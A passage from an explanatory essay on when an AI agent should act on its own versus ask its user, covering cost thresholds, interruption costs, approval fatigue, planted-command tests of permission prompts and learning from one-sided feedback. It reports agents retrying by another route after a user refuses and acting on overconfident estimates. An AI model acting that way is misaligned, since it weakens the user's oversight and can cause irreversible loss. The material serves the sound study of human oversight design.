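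However, a rough estimate of *F* is often good enough. If the agent underestimates *F* by a factor of *k*, it will sometimes act when it should have asked, but this adds at most (*k* − 1) × *c* to the expected loss of any such decision. If its estimate is half the true value, for example, the added loss is at most *c*, the same as one query. Overestimating *F* adds less than *c*, since the worst result is a needless query. The agent therefore doesn't need to know whether *F* is 50 or 100, though it should lean towards the higher figure. Treating an irreversible deletion as a move to the trash is a much more serious mistake, because it underestimates *F* by a factor of 25 and could add as much as 24 × *c*.

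The burden of asking also varies, even for the same user and the same question. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several agents that share one person's attention, with separate penalties for notifying the person, for their answer, and for the time each task remains unfinished. An agent with other work to do can benefit from asking early, because it can keep working while it waits for a reply. They also prove that no policy that considers each task separately is optimal, since one agent's question may delay another's. In 864 simulated cases, the average total penalty for a method that allowed for these delays was 18 to 31 percent lower than for three standard rules for when to ask.

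The rule also needs *p* to be well calibrated, meaning that users want 90 percent of the actions to which the agent gives a 90 percent probability. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the same upper threshold, 1 − *c*/*F*, for language-model agents, and shows that a constant bias in *p* is equivalent to moving the threshold. An agent that is overconfident by four percentage points will erase Mara's folder at a true probability of 0.95, believing it to be 0.99. The expected loss is then 5 units, compared with 1 for a query. With the same bias, the agent will send the newsletter at a true probability of 0.71, for an expected loss of 1.16 units. Overconfidence does the most damage where mistakes are hard to undo. It is also hardest to detect there, because telling 95 percent from 99 takes far more answers than the seven Mara has given.

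Some evidence suggests that models are worse calibrated on harder and more important questions. Dong and colleagues found that their two models, both from 2025, were reasonably well calibrated when guessing animals but less so when diagnosing diseases. Newer models may do better. The answers an agent gets when it asks for help can also be wrong. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) shows, in a model of junior AI agents consulting a senior one, that less reliable answers lower the threshold for acting.

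### When being asked matters in itself

If Mara was looking forward to choosing the birthday present, being asked has value to her beyond the information the agent gains. The analysis so far has left this out and treated a query as a burden justified only by that information. Let *v* again be the value to her of making a decision, apart from the outcome. If the agent acts alone, she loses *v* even if it buys exactly what she would have bought. The expected loss from acting becomes (1 − *p*) × *F* + *v*, so asking is better than acting when *p* is below 1 − (*c* − *v*)/*F*.

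If *v* is smaller than *c*, the threshold rises. With *F* = 4 and *v* = 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.875. But if *v* is greater than *c*, asking is better than acting at every value of *p*. The agent should then consult Mara however accurately it can predict her choices, even when it is certain which present she would pick.

Maes's agents and LookOut learned from people's behaviour what they were likely to do, but users decided how far the software could go alone, through thresholds or other settings. An agent that learns delegation preferences has to estimate *v* as well, or else define *p* as the probability that the user is content for it to act alone. Either way, watching Mara archive newsletters or counting her approvals isn't enough.

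If an answer would change neither what the agent believes nor what it may do, the question has no value as information, and an agent that counted only information would never ask it. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that offer help unprompted, notes that a question can also have value as politeness or for the relationship.

Tang and colleagues also argue that some limits shouldn't be treated as costs. Suppose Mara has never allowed the agent to use her savings, and it finds an offer that expires tonight while she is on a flight and can't answer. If the agent sets *F* at 100 and *M* at 400, the rule for an agent that can't ask lets it spend the money once *p* exceeds 0.2. They instead require permission before the agent compares costs, so no benefit can outweigh a lack of permission. The agent keeps a record of what the user has permitted, and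 only verified consent or withdrawal changes it. If permission is missing or unclear, the agent can still ask for it. "Never" in Mara's table of preferences works the same way, because it rules out acting whatever the probability.

### Options between acting and asking

An agent can also act and tell the user afterwards. Maes and Kozierok's agents kept a list of everything they had done on their own, and a user who read it could tell an agent not to repeat an action. A report takes less attention than a query because the user can read it at any time and the agent isn't waiting for a reply. But a report alone can only prevent a mistake from being repeated.

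Giving the user time to undo an action reduces the expected loss from a mistake. Let *s* be the chance that Mara notices a mistake in time and *r* the loss if she has to reverse it. The average loss from a wrong action is then *s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *F*. Suppose that the agent moves the folder, for which *F* = 100, to the trash for 30 days instead of erasing it. If *r* = 1 and Mara catches 97 percent of mistakes, the average loss from a mistake falls to about 4, and the threshold for acting drops from 0.99 to 0.75. If she catches only half, the average loss is still about 50 and the threshold is 0.98. Even a long undo period therefore helps little if the user doesn't read the agent's reports.

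Some designs give notice beforehand. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes a research agent that displays its plan but doesn't wait for comments, and interrupts mainly when it meets an obstacle such as a login page. This too protects only users who look at the plan. An undo period also can't take back information, so it would not have helped Matt Robb once the keyboard buyer had read his address. And it doesn't restore *v*, because a user who returns a present still hasn't chosen one.

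Preparing a draft leaves more of the decision with the user. LookOut did this whenever it filled in an appointment for the user to check and save. If it couldn't work out the day and time, it showed the relevant week of the calendar and left the rest to the user, following Horvitz's principle that under uncertainty, software should do less but do it correctly. Little is lost if Mara deletes a draft reply to her sister, so the agent can offer one at a much lower probability than it would need to send the message. She still has to read the draft, which makes drafting a poor choice for routine actions like archiving.

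Holding back doesn't have to be final either. Tang and colleagues count the chance to observe more and step in later as part of the value of staying silent. Horvitz found that people spent longer on longer messages before they were ready for scheduling help, and LookOut timed its offers accordingly. Fleming and Cohen proposed putting less pressing questions in a small box in the corner of the screen, which the user could open when they chose. For an agent that can ask later, the relevant *M* is the loss from the delay. If Mara loses 0.2 units when a newsletter stays in her inbox until evening and 1 unit when she is interrupted, then no value of *p* justifies interrupting her now. A client meeting that starts in an hour is different, because by evening it will be too late to move it.

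## What does a question cost the user?

The cost rule treats *c*, the cost of asking, as a single number, but that cost has three parts. The user spends a few seconds reading and answering the question. If they were busy, they also have to refocus on what they were doing. And they become a little less likely to read the next question properly.

Of the three burdens a query places on the user, time matters least. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a programming agent that learns when to check in, puts an unnecessary check-in at two seconds of a developer's time. At that rate, a hundred queries a day would take less than four minutes. The other two burdens are the reason an agent shouldn't ask about everything.

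### Getting back to work

In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) logged the computer use of 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks. After people left their work to look at an email alert, they took an average of nine and a half minutes to return to any of the programs they had been using, and about 16 minutes more to resume working. For instant messages, they took an average of 8 minutes to return and another 11 to 12 to resume working. After 27 percent of alerts, people took more than two hours to resume work in the window they had just been using.

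These figures almost certainly overstate how much time an approval query takes from the user. Once people had opened their email, they read and answered other messages, which was also work. The study had no comparison period without alerts, and everyone the researchers interviewed said they often checked email unprompted. The times also varied so much that a few long absences probably account for a large part of the averages. Still, a query that sends the user to another app makes it easy for them to drift into other tasks too. People returned sooner to windows that had stayed mostly visible, which is a reason to show a query in a small card beside the user's work.

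Lost time may be the wrong measure anyway. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had 48 people, most of them students, play a personnel manager answering emails. In some rounds a "supervisor" interrupted them with questions every two minutes. Leaving out the time spent on interruptions, people finished faster when interrupted, in about 20.5 minutes instead of 22.8, with no more errors and slightly shorter emails. But they rated their stress at more than 9 on a 20-point scale, up from 6.9, and reported more frustration and effort, which a product team would miss if it measured only its users' output.

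Very short interruptions can also cause mistakes. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, gave people a task that required keeping their place in a sequence of steps. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate of errors in the sequence, and those averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. Reading and answering an approval query can easily take that long, so even a quick one may lead to mistakes when the user is halfway through a tax form.

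### Estimating the cost for one person

The same query costs Mara more in a meeting than over coffee. *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, by Horvitz and Apacible (2003), describes a way to put a price on the difference. Users state how many dollars they would pay to avoid each kind of interruption in each state they might be in. Software then estimates the probability of each state from their typing, open programs, calendar, microphone and camera, and averages the prices:

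expected cost of interruption = sum over states of (probability of the state × cost in that state)

Suppose Mara would pay 10 cents to avoid a query when she is easy to interrupt, 50 cents when she is moderately busy, and $2 when she is concentrating. If the probabilities of these three states are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a query costs her 37 cents on average. If they are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, it costs $1.51, about four times as much.

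To train the software, two office workers each watched five hours of video of themselves at work and marked when an interruption would have been slightly, moderately or very disruptive. The software then predicted the right level 73 percent of the time for one of them and 64 percent for the other. Always guessing each person's most common level would have been right 53 and 37 percent of the time. The software's scores are probably too high, because the researchers cut the recordings into two-second pieces and picked the test pieces at random, so many came from seconds before or after a piece used in training.

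When Horvitz and Apacible used one person's model to predict the other's answers, accuracy fell to 28 and 32 percent, worse than guessing. A model trained on three people, including the person being predicted, reached 55 and 66 percent. The burden of a question therefore depends partly on the person, and an agent has to learn it, as it learns delegation preferences. One way is to ask the user at intervals during a training phase, as the system in *BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible) does, but these questions also interrupt the user.

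The 2003 software also predicted when the user would next be easy to interrupt. With such a prediction, an agent could hold its question about a newsletter until Mara's meeting ended.

### When users stop reading

The third cost is the effect on later questions. Product data suggest that this effect is large, though the most quoted figures are weak evidence for it. Claude Code's 97 percent approval rate is close to the one that Giri and Raina (2026) report for Kiro, Amazon's programming agent, in *Introducing "Approve for me" in Kiro*. During one week, Kiro's command-line version asked for permission before 15.8 percent of tool calls, and users approved 97.1 percent of the requests. In 13.4 percent of sessions, users had turned the requests off from the start.

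A 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a user who reads every word will still approve 97 percent of the proposed commands if that many are acceptable. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are clearly capable of saying no. But people have more reasons to reject a plan than a command, because a plan contains many choices they may want to change, and sending it back is a normal part of working out what to do.

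To tell careful approval from reflex, researchers need queries with known right answers. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, blocked it. About 17 percent blocked it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's auto mode, in which an automatic classifier reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and let through 6 that testers had blocked.

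The 13.6 percent rate may not hold for users in general. The testers worked in a staged environment rather than on their own projects, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result when it announced that auto mode would become the default. Fatigue may not fully explain the fall from 17 to 5 percent, since testers who skim also get through more prompts. Planting dangerous commands measures how many bad actions each reviewer catches but not how many good ones it blocks.

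The 13.6 percent rate may also be too low for the ordinary unwanted actions that delegation preferences are mostly about. If Claude Code's users caught only that share of them, their 3 percent refusal rate would imply that about 22 percent of the commands they were asked to approve were unwanted, which seems too high. Users probably notice more often when an agent is doing the wrong job than when a command is dangerous.

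Evidence from real work agrees with the experiment but is less dramatic. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents on GitHub. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. From their earliest reviews to their latest, the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. The agents may have become better, which would justify some of the extra approvals, and the study had no direct measure of the code's quality. However, the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to be those whose comments fell most, which suggests they were looking less closely.

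Some prompts don't give even a careful reader enough information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found this problem in 31 of the 290 incident reports it examined. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the script. Refusing can also be more trouble than approving. Salerno and colleagues note that agents are designed to try another approach after a refusal, and the new approach may need permission too.

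Impatient users may also approve more than the action in front of them. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that only 3 of its 16 study participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. The sample is tiny, but the behaviour is a serious problem for a learner because it creates a standing rule from momentary irritation.

### The cost rule for an inattentive user

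The cost rule assumed that the user always answers correctly. Suppose instead that they approve every action they want but catch only a share *r* of the ones they don't. Asking then leaves some of the risk in place, and its expected cost is:

*c* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*) × *F*

As before, *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, and *F* is the loss from a wrong action. Acting without asking has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and a query removes a fraction *r* of it. Asking is better than acting only when this reduction exceeds *c*, the burden of the query on the user, which requires *p* to be below 1 − *c*/(*rF*).

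The table applies this to the two actions from the earlier example, again with *c* = 1.

| Share of unwanted actions the user catches | Erasing a folder (*F* = 100): asking beats acting if *p* is below | Moving a newsletter to the trash (*F* = 4): asking beats acting if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 17% (testers early in a session) | 0.94 | never |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 0.93 | never |
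| 5% (testers after 50 or more prompts) | 0.80 | never |

The threshold falls because asking has become less useful. Acting is as dangerous as before, so the agent should not treat the lower threshold as permission to act more often. If it is 95 percent sure that Mara wants a folder erased, there is still a one in twenty chance that erasing it will destroy something she needs, and the expected loss is 5 units whether or not she reads her queries.

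The agent can also leave the folder alone, which costs *p* × *M*, where *M* is the cost of missing a wanted action. With *M* = 5, as before, these are the expected costs when the agent is 90 percent sure:

- erase the folder without asking: 10 units
- ask a user who catches every mistake: 1 unit
- ask a user who catches 13.6 percent of mistakes: 9.6 units
- leave the folder alone: 4.5 units

An agent that knew its user was inattentive should hold back here. Asking such a user about a folder is never the best choice. Asking helps most at the value of *p* where acting and holding back are equally good, and even there it is worthwhile only if *r* exceeds *c*/*F* + *c*/*M*. With these invented costs, Mara would have to catch at least 21 percent of mistaken erasures before any query about an erasure was worth sending, and at least 45 percent of mistakes with newsletters before any query about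 those was. Anthropic's testers fell short of both figures even at the start of a session.

Needless queries make this worse. At *p* = 0.9, a query about the folder reduces expected loss by 1.7 units if Mara is as alert as the testers were early on. If she has already clicked through fifty queries about newsletters and is as inattentive as the testers were by then, it reduces expected loss by only 0.5 units, less than the burden of answering it. An agent that evaluates each query separately will miss this, because the harm from the fifty queries falls on a later decision. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly attention recovers, for instance overnight.

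Improving the questions helps as much as asking fewer of them. If a clearer query about the folder raised *r* from 0.136 to 0.6, it would remove more than four times as much risk for the same interruption. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, notes that many products show only a raw command, which non-technical users generally can't judge, and some ask for permission with no context. A query such as "Erase the folder Taxes 2025 (214 files, no backup)?" would give Mara a far better chance of noticing a mistake.

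### Choosing the moment

An agent can also save the user's attention by asking about several steps at once. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes systems in which the user approves a plan instead of each step. Many developers seem to want something between these two. Shukla and colleagues surveyed 21 experienced engineers, of whom 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones and another 2 wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

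Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out where to place such check-ins. They first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel. When the final result looked wrong, people usually went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from there. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

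From this the researchers built a model of the user's time. Suppose the user has verified the work up to step *i* and will next check it after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task is:

*T*(*i*, *j*) = time to check + P(no error) × *B*(*j*) + sum over each step *m* of P(first error at *m*) × [time to find, correct and redo + *B*(*m* − 1)]

*B*(*k*) is the shortest expected time to finish once everything up to step *k* is known to be correct. A program computes it backwards from the last step, choosing the best next check from each starting point. In one example, an agent has five steps with success rates of 70, 70, 90, 85 and 85 percent, and checking, inspecting and redoing a step all take the same time. Once the first step is verified, the best schedule is to check after the second and third steps and run the last two without a check between them.

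Zhou and colleagues tried the schedules on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, scheduled checks cut the average time by 13.54 percent, from 265 to 229 seconds. People checked more often, but each check took 38 percent less time because they only had to review the latest steps. Thirty-nine of the 48 preferred the scheduled checks, and 77 percent disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow.

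Scheduled checks had very different effects depending on when the agent made its mistake. They cut the time taken by about 29 percent when the error came early and 2 percent when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5 percent when it came late. All the trials compared contained an error. At the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have had none, and the extra checks would only have slowed those down. Agents have also become more reliable since the study, which is a reason to space checks further apart. Participants had little chance to become complacent, because sessions lasted about 15 minutes and nearly every trial contained a mistake.

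The model is more useful for supervising long tasks than for deciding when to ask permission. It accounts only for the user's time and assumes the agent can redo any step, so it would space checks the same way whether the next step sets a filter or sends an email. Zhou and colleagues themselves suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

Approving a plan in advance has a different weakness, which also showed up in their first study. The agents' most common error was to do something other than what they had listed. One agent planned to click July 4 as the start date of a trip but selected July 9, so a user who had approved the plan would still have got the wrong date. Mara's assistant could reasonably ask her to approve a whole trip at once, but it should show her the actual dates and price again before it pays.

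Asking about related actions together has a similar trade-off. One evening query about twelve newsletters interrupts Mara once instead of twelve times, but she could easily overlook a friend's letter among them. The agent should ask about any doubtful item separately.

### Weighing an answer against its price

The cost rule also leaves out how an answer helps with later decisions. Kapoor, Horvitz and Basu (2007), in *Selective Supervision*, show how to include that benefit. Their program learned to sort items into two classes from examples that a person had labelled. Labelling took effort, so the program had to decide which labels were worth requesting. For each unlabelled item *j*, it calculated:

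value of asking about *j* = *J* − *J*ⱼ − *C*ⱼ

Here *J* is the current expected cost of all the program's classification mistakes, *J*ⱼ is the expected cost once item *j* is labeled, and *C*ⱼ is the cost of getting that label. All three are in the same currency. Because the label isn't available beforehand, the program calculates the expected cost of its mistakes under each of the two possible answers and averages them, weighted by the answers' probabilities. It asks about the item with the highest value and can stop when no value is above zero.

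The researchers tested the method on 207 voicemails that one person had received over eight months. Labelling a message required someone to listen to it, so they priced each label at one cent per second of the message. They priced a mistake at 10 dollars. The program started with two labelled messages and chose 20 more for labelling.

| Question about each message | Accuracy, chosen labels | Accuracy, random labels | Total cost, chosen labels | Total cost, random labels |
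|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the caller personally close? | 72.9% | 67.8% | $519 | $635 |
| Is the caller on a mobile phone? | 66.9% | 63.0% | $632 | $728 |
| Is the message urgent? | 53.2% | 53.2% | $900 | $913 |

Choosing the labels helped with the first two questions. It made no significant difference to the third, probably because the available features, such as pitch, pauses and time of day, revealed little about urgency, and choosing labels well can't make up for missing information. The labels were also very cheap compared with the mistakes. In the first row, about 50 misclassified messages at 10 dollars each account for nearly all of the 519 dollars. So the experiment shows that well-chosen questions reduce mistakes, but it hardly tests what to do when questions are expensive.

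The same calculation also affects which questions Mara's assistant should ask. Suppose it is 70 percent sure that she would be content for it to archive a receipt, and a wrong action again means a loss of 4 units. Archiving one receipt without asking has an expected loss of 1.2 units, so a reliable answer about that receipt alone barely justifies an interruption with a loss of 1 unit, and doesn't justify one with a loss of 3. If twenty more receipts are coming and her answer would settle them all, it is worth about 25 units, and the assistant should ask even if the interruption means a loss of 3.

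Kapoor and colleagues' method estimates the value of one question at a time, so it may stop asking when no single answer would justify the interruption but several together would. It also assumes that every label is correct and that the twentieth question burdens the user no more than the first. An agent that used it with Mara would have to assign each query a greater burden as the day's total grew, and trust her later answers less.

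## How much can a few approvals show?

Mara has approved archiving a newsletter five times and has never refused, but five approvals may be too few for her assistant to stop asking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that if a user always approves web searches, the agent could approve them automatically in future. Little can go wrong with a web search, so this rule may do no harm. But "always" could mean two approvals or two thousand, which support very different conclusions.

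### Five approvals and no refusals

Suppose Mara would refuse some fixed share *q* of newsletter archivings, and that her answers are independent of one another. The probability that she approves *n* in a row is then (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For five approvals and a *q* of 45 percent, it is 0.55⁵, or about 5 percent. A larger *q* would make her record even less likely, so 45 percent is a 95 percent upper bound on the share she would refuse. In general:

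upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive this formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. They warn against concluding from such a trial that the treatment is harmless.

| Approvals in a row, with no refusals | Upper bound on the share the user would refuse |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
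| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Mara's true *q* is probably much lower than 45 percent, which is only the worst case that five approvals leave open. If the agent starts by treating every value of *q* as equally likely, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of a sixth approval at (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 86 percent. If the five approvals were for moving newsletters to the trash, and each meant that Mara was content for the agent to act alone, the cost rule would let it move the next one without asking her, because that action needs a probability of only 75 percent. Erasing a folder is more dangerous and needs 99 percent, which by the same formula takes 98 approvals of folder erasures.

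Both calculations also assume the five newsletters are a fair sample of future ones. If all five were issues of the same weekly digest, Mara has in effect answered one question, and the upper bound for one answer is 95 percent. If the assistant asked only about newsletters it was already fairly sure of, her answers reveal little about doubtful ones, such as a newsletter with a ticket code at the bottom. The calculations also don't apply to receipts, no matter how many newsletters she is asked about.

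### What a hurried yes is worth

When a study reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to check how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long. With approval queries, the job of looking for problems falls to the user.

Suppose Mara approves everything she wants but catches only a share *r* of what she doesn't. The upper bound on the share of unwanted actions is then the earlier bound divided by *r*. If *r* is 13.6 percent, the figure from Anthropic's test with planted commands, twenty approvals in a row can't rule out that every action is unwanted, because she would approve twenty unwanted actions in a row slightly more than 5 percent of the time. After 299 approvals the bound is about 7 percent, and lowering it to 1 percent takes about 2,200 approvals.

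Bayes' rule gives the weight of a single answer. An approval multiplies the odds that an action is acceptable to the user by this factor:

P(approve, if acceptable) ÷ P(approve, if unacceptable)

| User | Approves acceptable actions | Approves unacceptable actions | Factor for one approval | Factor for five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 97% | 10% | 9.7 | about 86,000 |
| Like Anthropic's testers overall | 97% | 86.4% | 1.12 | 1.8 |
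| Like the testers after 50 or more prompts | 97% | 95% | 1.02 | 1.1 |

These factors are only illustrative because they combine figures from different settings. The 97 percent is the approval rate for all of Claude Code's permission prompts, not just those for acceptable actions. The testers' figures come from dangerous commands in a staged project, and the careful user is invented. If the assistant starts with even odds that Mara finds an action acceptable, one approval raises the probability to 91 percent if she answers like the careful user, but five approvals raise it only to 64 percent if she answers like the testers.

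Refusals are far stronger evidence than approvals when the user is inattentive. By the same figures, a user like the testers refuses 3 percent of acceptable actions and 13.6 percent of unacceptable ones, so one refusal divides the odds by about 4.5. It takes 13 approvals to offset that, so an agent that subtracted refusals from approvals would badly misjudge such a user.

The figure of 86,000 is far too high for any real person because it depends on the five answers being independent. People tend either to read several queries carefully or to click through them all. Suppose Mara has an even chance of reading a whole batch as the careful user would, and otherwise approves all of it unread. One approval then multiplies the odds by 1.8, and five from the same batch multiply them by only 1.9. Five approvals from five separate batches would multiply them by 18 if her attention in each batch were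 independent of her attention in the others. An agent should therefore record when each answer arrived as well as the number of answers.

An approval is also stronger evidence when the query is better. In an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), reviewers approved fewer unsafe requests when they could see the relevant evidence. A summary of the action's consequences was associated with a further drop, though the size of that effect was uncertain. People who saw the summary also approved slightly fewer harmless requests than those who saw only a log. If a clearer query halved how often the testers approved unacceptable actions, one approval would multiply the odds by about 2.2 instead of 1.12.

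The agent could instead learn how a particular person's answers tend to go wrong. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a system that learns to correct an expert's answers eventually does better than one that takes them as they are, as long as the corrections keep helping on average. But learning the corrections takes many answers, and Mara has given seven.

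### What assumptions buy

An agent can learn much more from each answer if it assumes the answer also applies to other cases. Suppose prices are in whole dollars up to 999, and if Mara would refuse a purchase at one price, she would also refuse it at any higher price. The most she would approve is then one of the 1,000 amounts from 0 to 999. If she approves a purchase of 500 dollars, her limit is at least 500, and if she refuses, it is lower. Either answer rules out half the possibilities, so ten such questions are enough to find the limit, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Without the assumption, the agent could not infer anything about 400 dollars from an approval at 500, and it would have to ask about all 999 prices.

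If Mara refused the 60-dollar purchase because of its price, her refusal would reduce the 1,000 possible limits to 60, and the agent could find the right one with six more questions. If she refused because she disliked the shop, the agent has ruled out 940 possible limits without evidence.

Her later answers wouldn't expose the mistake either. When an agent searches by halves, each new price lies between the highest one she has approved and the lowest she has refused, so any series of answers fits some limit. Suppose her real limit is 50 dollars but she approves a 500-dollar purchase by reflex. Every later query is for more than 500, so she refuses them all, and the agent concludes that her limit is 500. To discover the error, it would have to ask a question it thinks it can already answer, such as whether she would approve 200.

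Features that have no natural order are harder to search. Eight yes-or-no features of an email action, such as whether the recipient is a stranger, whether there is an attachment, and whether the action is hard to undo, combine into 2⁸, or 256, kinds of case. If the features are unrelated and Mara's answer in one case has no bearing on any other, the agent needs at least 256 questions. Collecting twenty approvals for each kind would take 5,120 questions and still leave an upper bound of 14 percent on her refusal rate for each.

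The next table shows how quickly the number falls when the agent assumes more. Every row requires that Mara answers correctly, and the last three also require that she would approve an action with none of the eight features.

| What the agent assumes | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Every combination has its own answer | 256 |
| Mara objects to certain features and certain pairs of features | up to 36 |
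| Mara objects to certain features, whatever else is true | 8 |
| Mara objects to exactly one feature | 3 |

If an agent assumes that Mara objects only to single features, it can test eight features by asking about eight actions, each with one feature. But she may be happy for it to send attachments and to write to strangers, yet not want it to send attachments to strangers. Finding all such pairs can take 28 more questions. The agent saves questions by assuming how her answers generalize, but it can check that assumption only by asking some of the questions it skipped.

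### Acting alone ends the answers

Once Mara's assistant decides that she wants newsletters archived, it stops asking about them and gets no more answers. This is one-sided feedback, which Long, Helmbold and Littlestone (2000) studied in *Apple tasting*. As Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) describe the problem in *Apple Tasting*, a learner receives a series of apples and must taste or discard each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. Spam filters have the same problem, because users rarely look through the spam folder and so don't report the good messages in it.

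For Mara's assistant, asking her about an action is like tasting an apple, and acting without asking is like discarding one. A good apple is an action she would have refused or wanted to decide herself. Tasting a rotten apple is a needless query, and discarding a good one is a false allow, which the assistant never finds out about.

Suppose Mara is happy for the assistant to archive every newsletter except those from one sender, but the assistant doesn't know which sender. If she corrected every mistake, it could archive everything and make only one mistake, on the first newsletter from that sender. If it learns only by asking, it will keep archiving that sender's newsletters unless it sometimes asks even when it expects her to approve.

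Suppose the assistant asks about each of *T* newsletters with probability ε. It will make at most about ε × *T* needless queries and, on average, up to 1/ε false allows before it happens to ask about the right sender. The total is smallest, at 2√*T*, when ε is 1/√*T*. With 10,000 newsletters, the assistant should ask about one in a hundred, and can expect up to 100 needless queries and 100 false allows instead of a single mistake.

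Long and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If a learner with full feedback would make at most *M*₊ needless queries and *M*₋ false allows, then with one-sided feedback it can keep its expected mistakes to *M*₊ + 2√(*T* × *M*₋). Raman and colleagues showed that for a lone exception like Mara's sender, every method's mistakes grow at least in proportion to √*T* in the worst case. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) gives a method for combining predictions from several experts that achieves roughly this rate without randomness, so the agent does not have to choose its questions at random.

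The opposite problem is easy for an agent that asks by default. If Mara wants to decide about every newsletter except those from one sender, the agent will make one needless query and then know the exception. An agent should therefore start by asking and gradually do more alone, because if it starts by acting, it may never hear about its mistakes.

These totals count a false allow and a needless query as equally bad. If a false allow has weight *F* and a query has weight *c*, the best probability of asking in the lone-exception example is √(*F*/(*c* × *T*)). For 10,000 actions and *c* = 1, this is 2 percent when *F* is 4 and 10 percent when *F* is 100. So even an agent that is fairly sure of its user's preferences should keep asking occasionally, and more often when mistakes are serious.

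An agent with a full inbox can also choose which newsletter to consider next. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) prove in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* that such a learner's mistakes follow one of exactly four patterns as the number of cases grows. They stay below a fixed number, grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of cases, grow roughly with its square root, or grow in proportion to it. The square root applies to Mara's unknown sender, because the exception could be in any number of places, so her assistant's mistakes keep growing even when it chooses the order. Mistakes grow in proportion to the number of cases when there is no limit to how many can have unrelated answers.

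Mara's silence is evidence of approval only if she might have noticed and objected to an unwanted action. If she would notice and object to one in twenty unwanted archivings, each archiving without a complaint multiplies the odds that she is content by 1/0.95, or about 1.05. If she never looks at the archive, the factor is exactly 1, and a thousand archivings without a complaint show nothing. *Missing data as data* draws a similar distinction with burglaries. If 99 percent of a city's residents say they haven't had one, burglary there is at least rare, but hearing the same from only 10 percent is much weaker evidence. The assistant could record whether Mara opened its list of completed actions, and count her silence as evidence only for actions she had a chance to see.

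### Learning from a mentor

The apple-tasting results allow an agent to make mistakes as long as there aren't too many, which doesn't help when a single mistake could be irreparable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces a long series of cases. In each case, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. It learns only from the mentor and never observes how risky its own actions were. Its regret is the mentor's chance of getting through the whole series without a catastrophe, minus the agent's chance.

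They first show that if the mentor's behaviour can follow any pattern, an agent that asks about a shrinking share of cases will, in the worst case, have regret approaching 1. In that case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

The proof divides the possible cases into many sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent can't learn about one section from an answer in another. This is the problem of the 256 unrelated cases on a larger scale. Suppose there are a million decisions and 10,000 sections, and the agent has asked in very few of them. It has to guess almost everywhere and is wrong about half a million times. In one version of the construction, each wrong guess carries an average catastrophe risk of only 1 in 40,000, but after that many wrong guesses, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 4 in a million.

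The positive result is that both the regret and the share of cases in which the agent asks can approach zero as the series gets longer. It requires several conditions:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy, so the same case always gets the same answer.
- An action that the mentor takes in one case is almost as safe in similar cases, an assumption called local generalization.
- The agent knows a set of possible policies that includes the mentor's, and the set is simple enough to learn from.

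One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases for which the set allows every combination of answers. For spending limits it is 1, because no limit lets Mara approve the more expensive of two purchases and refuse the cheaper one. For the 256 unrelated cases it is 256. The proof requires either a finite VC dimension and cases random enough not to be concentrated in a few places, or a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure that works even if an opponent picks the cases.

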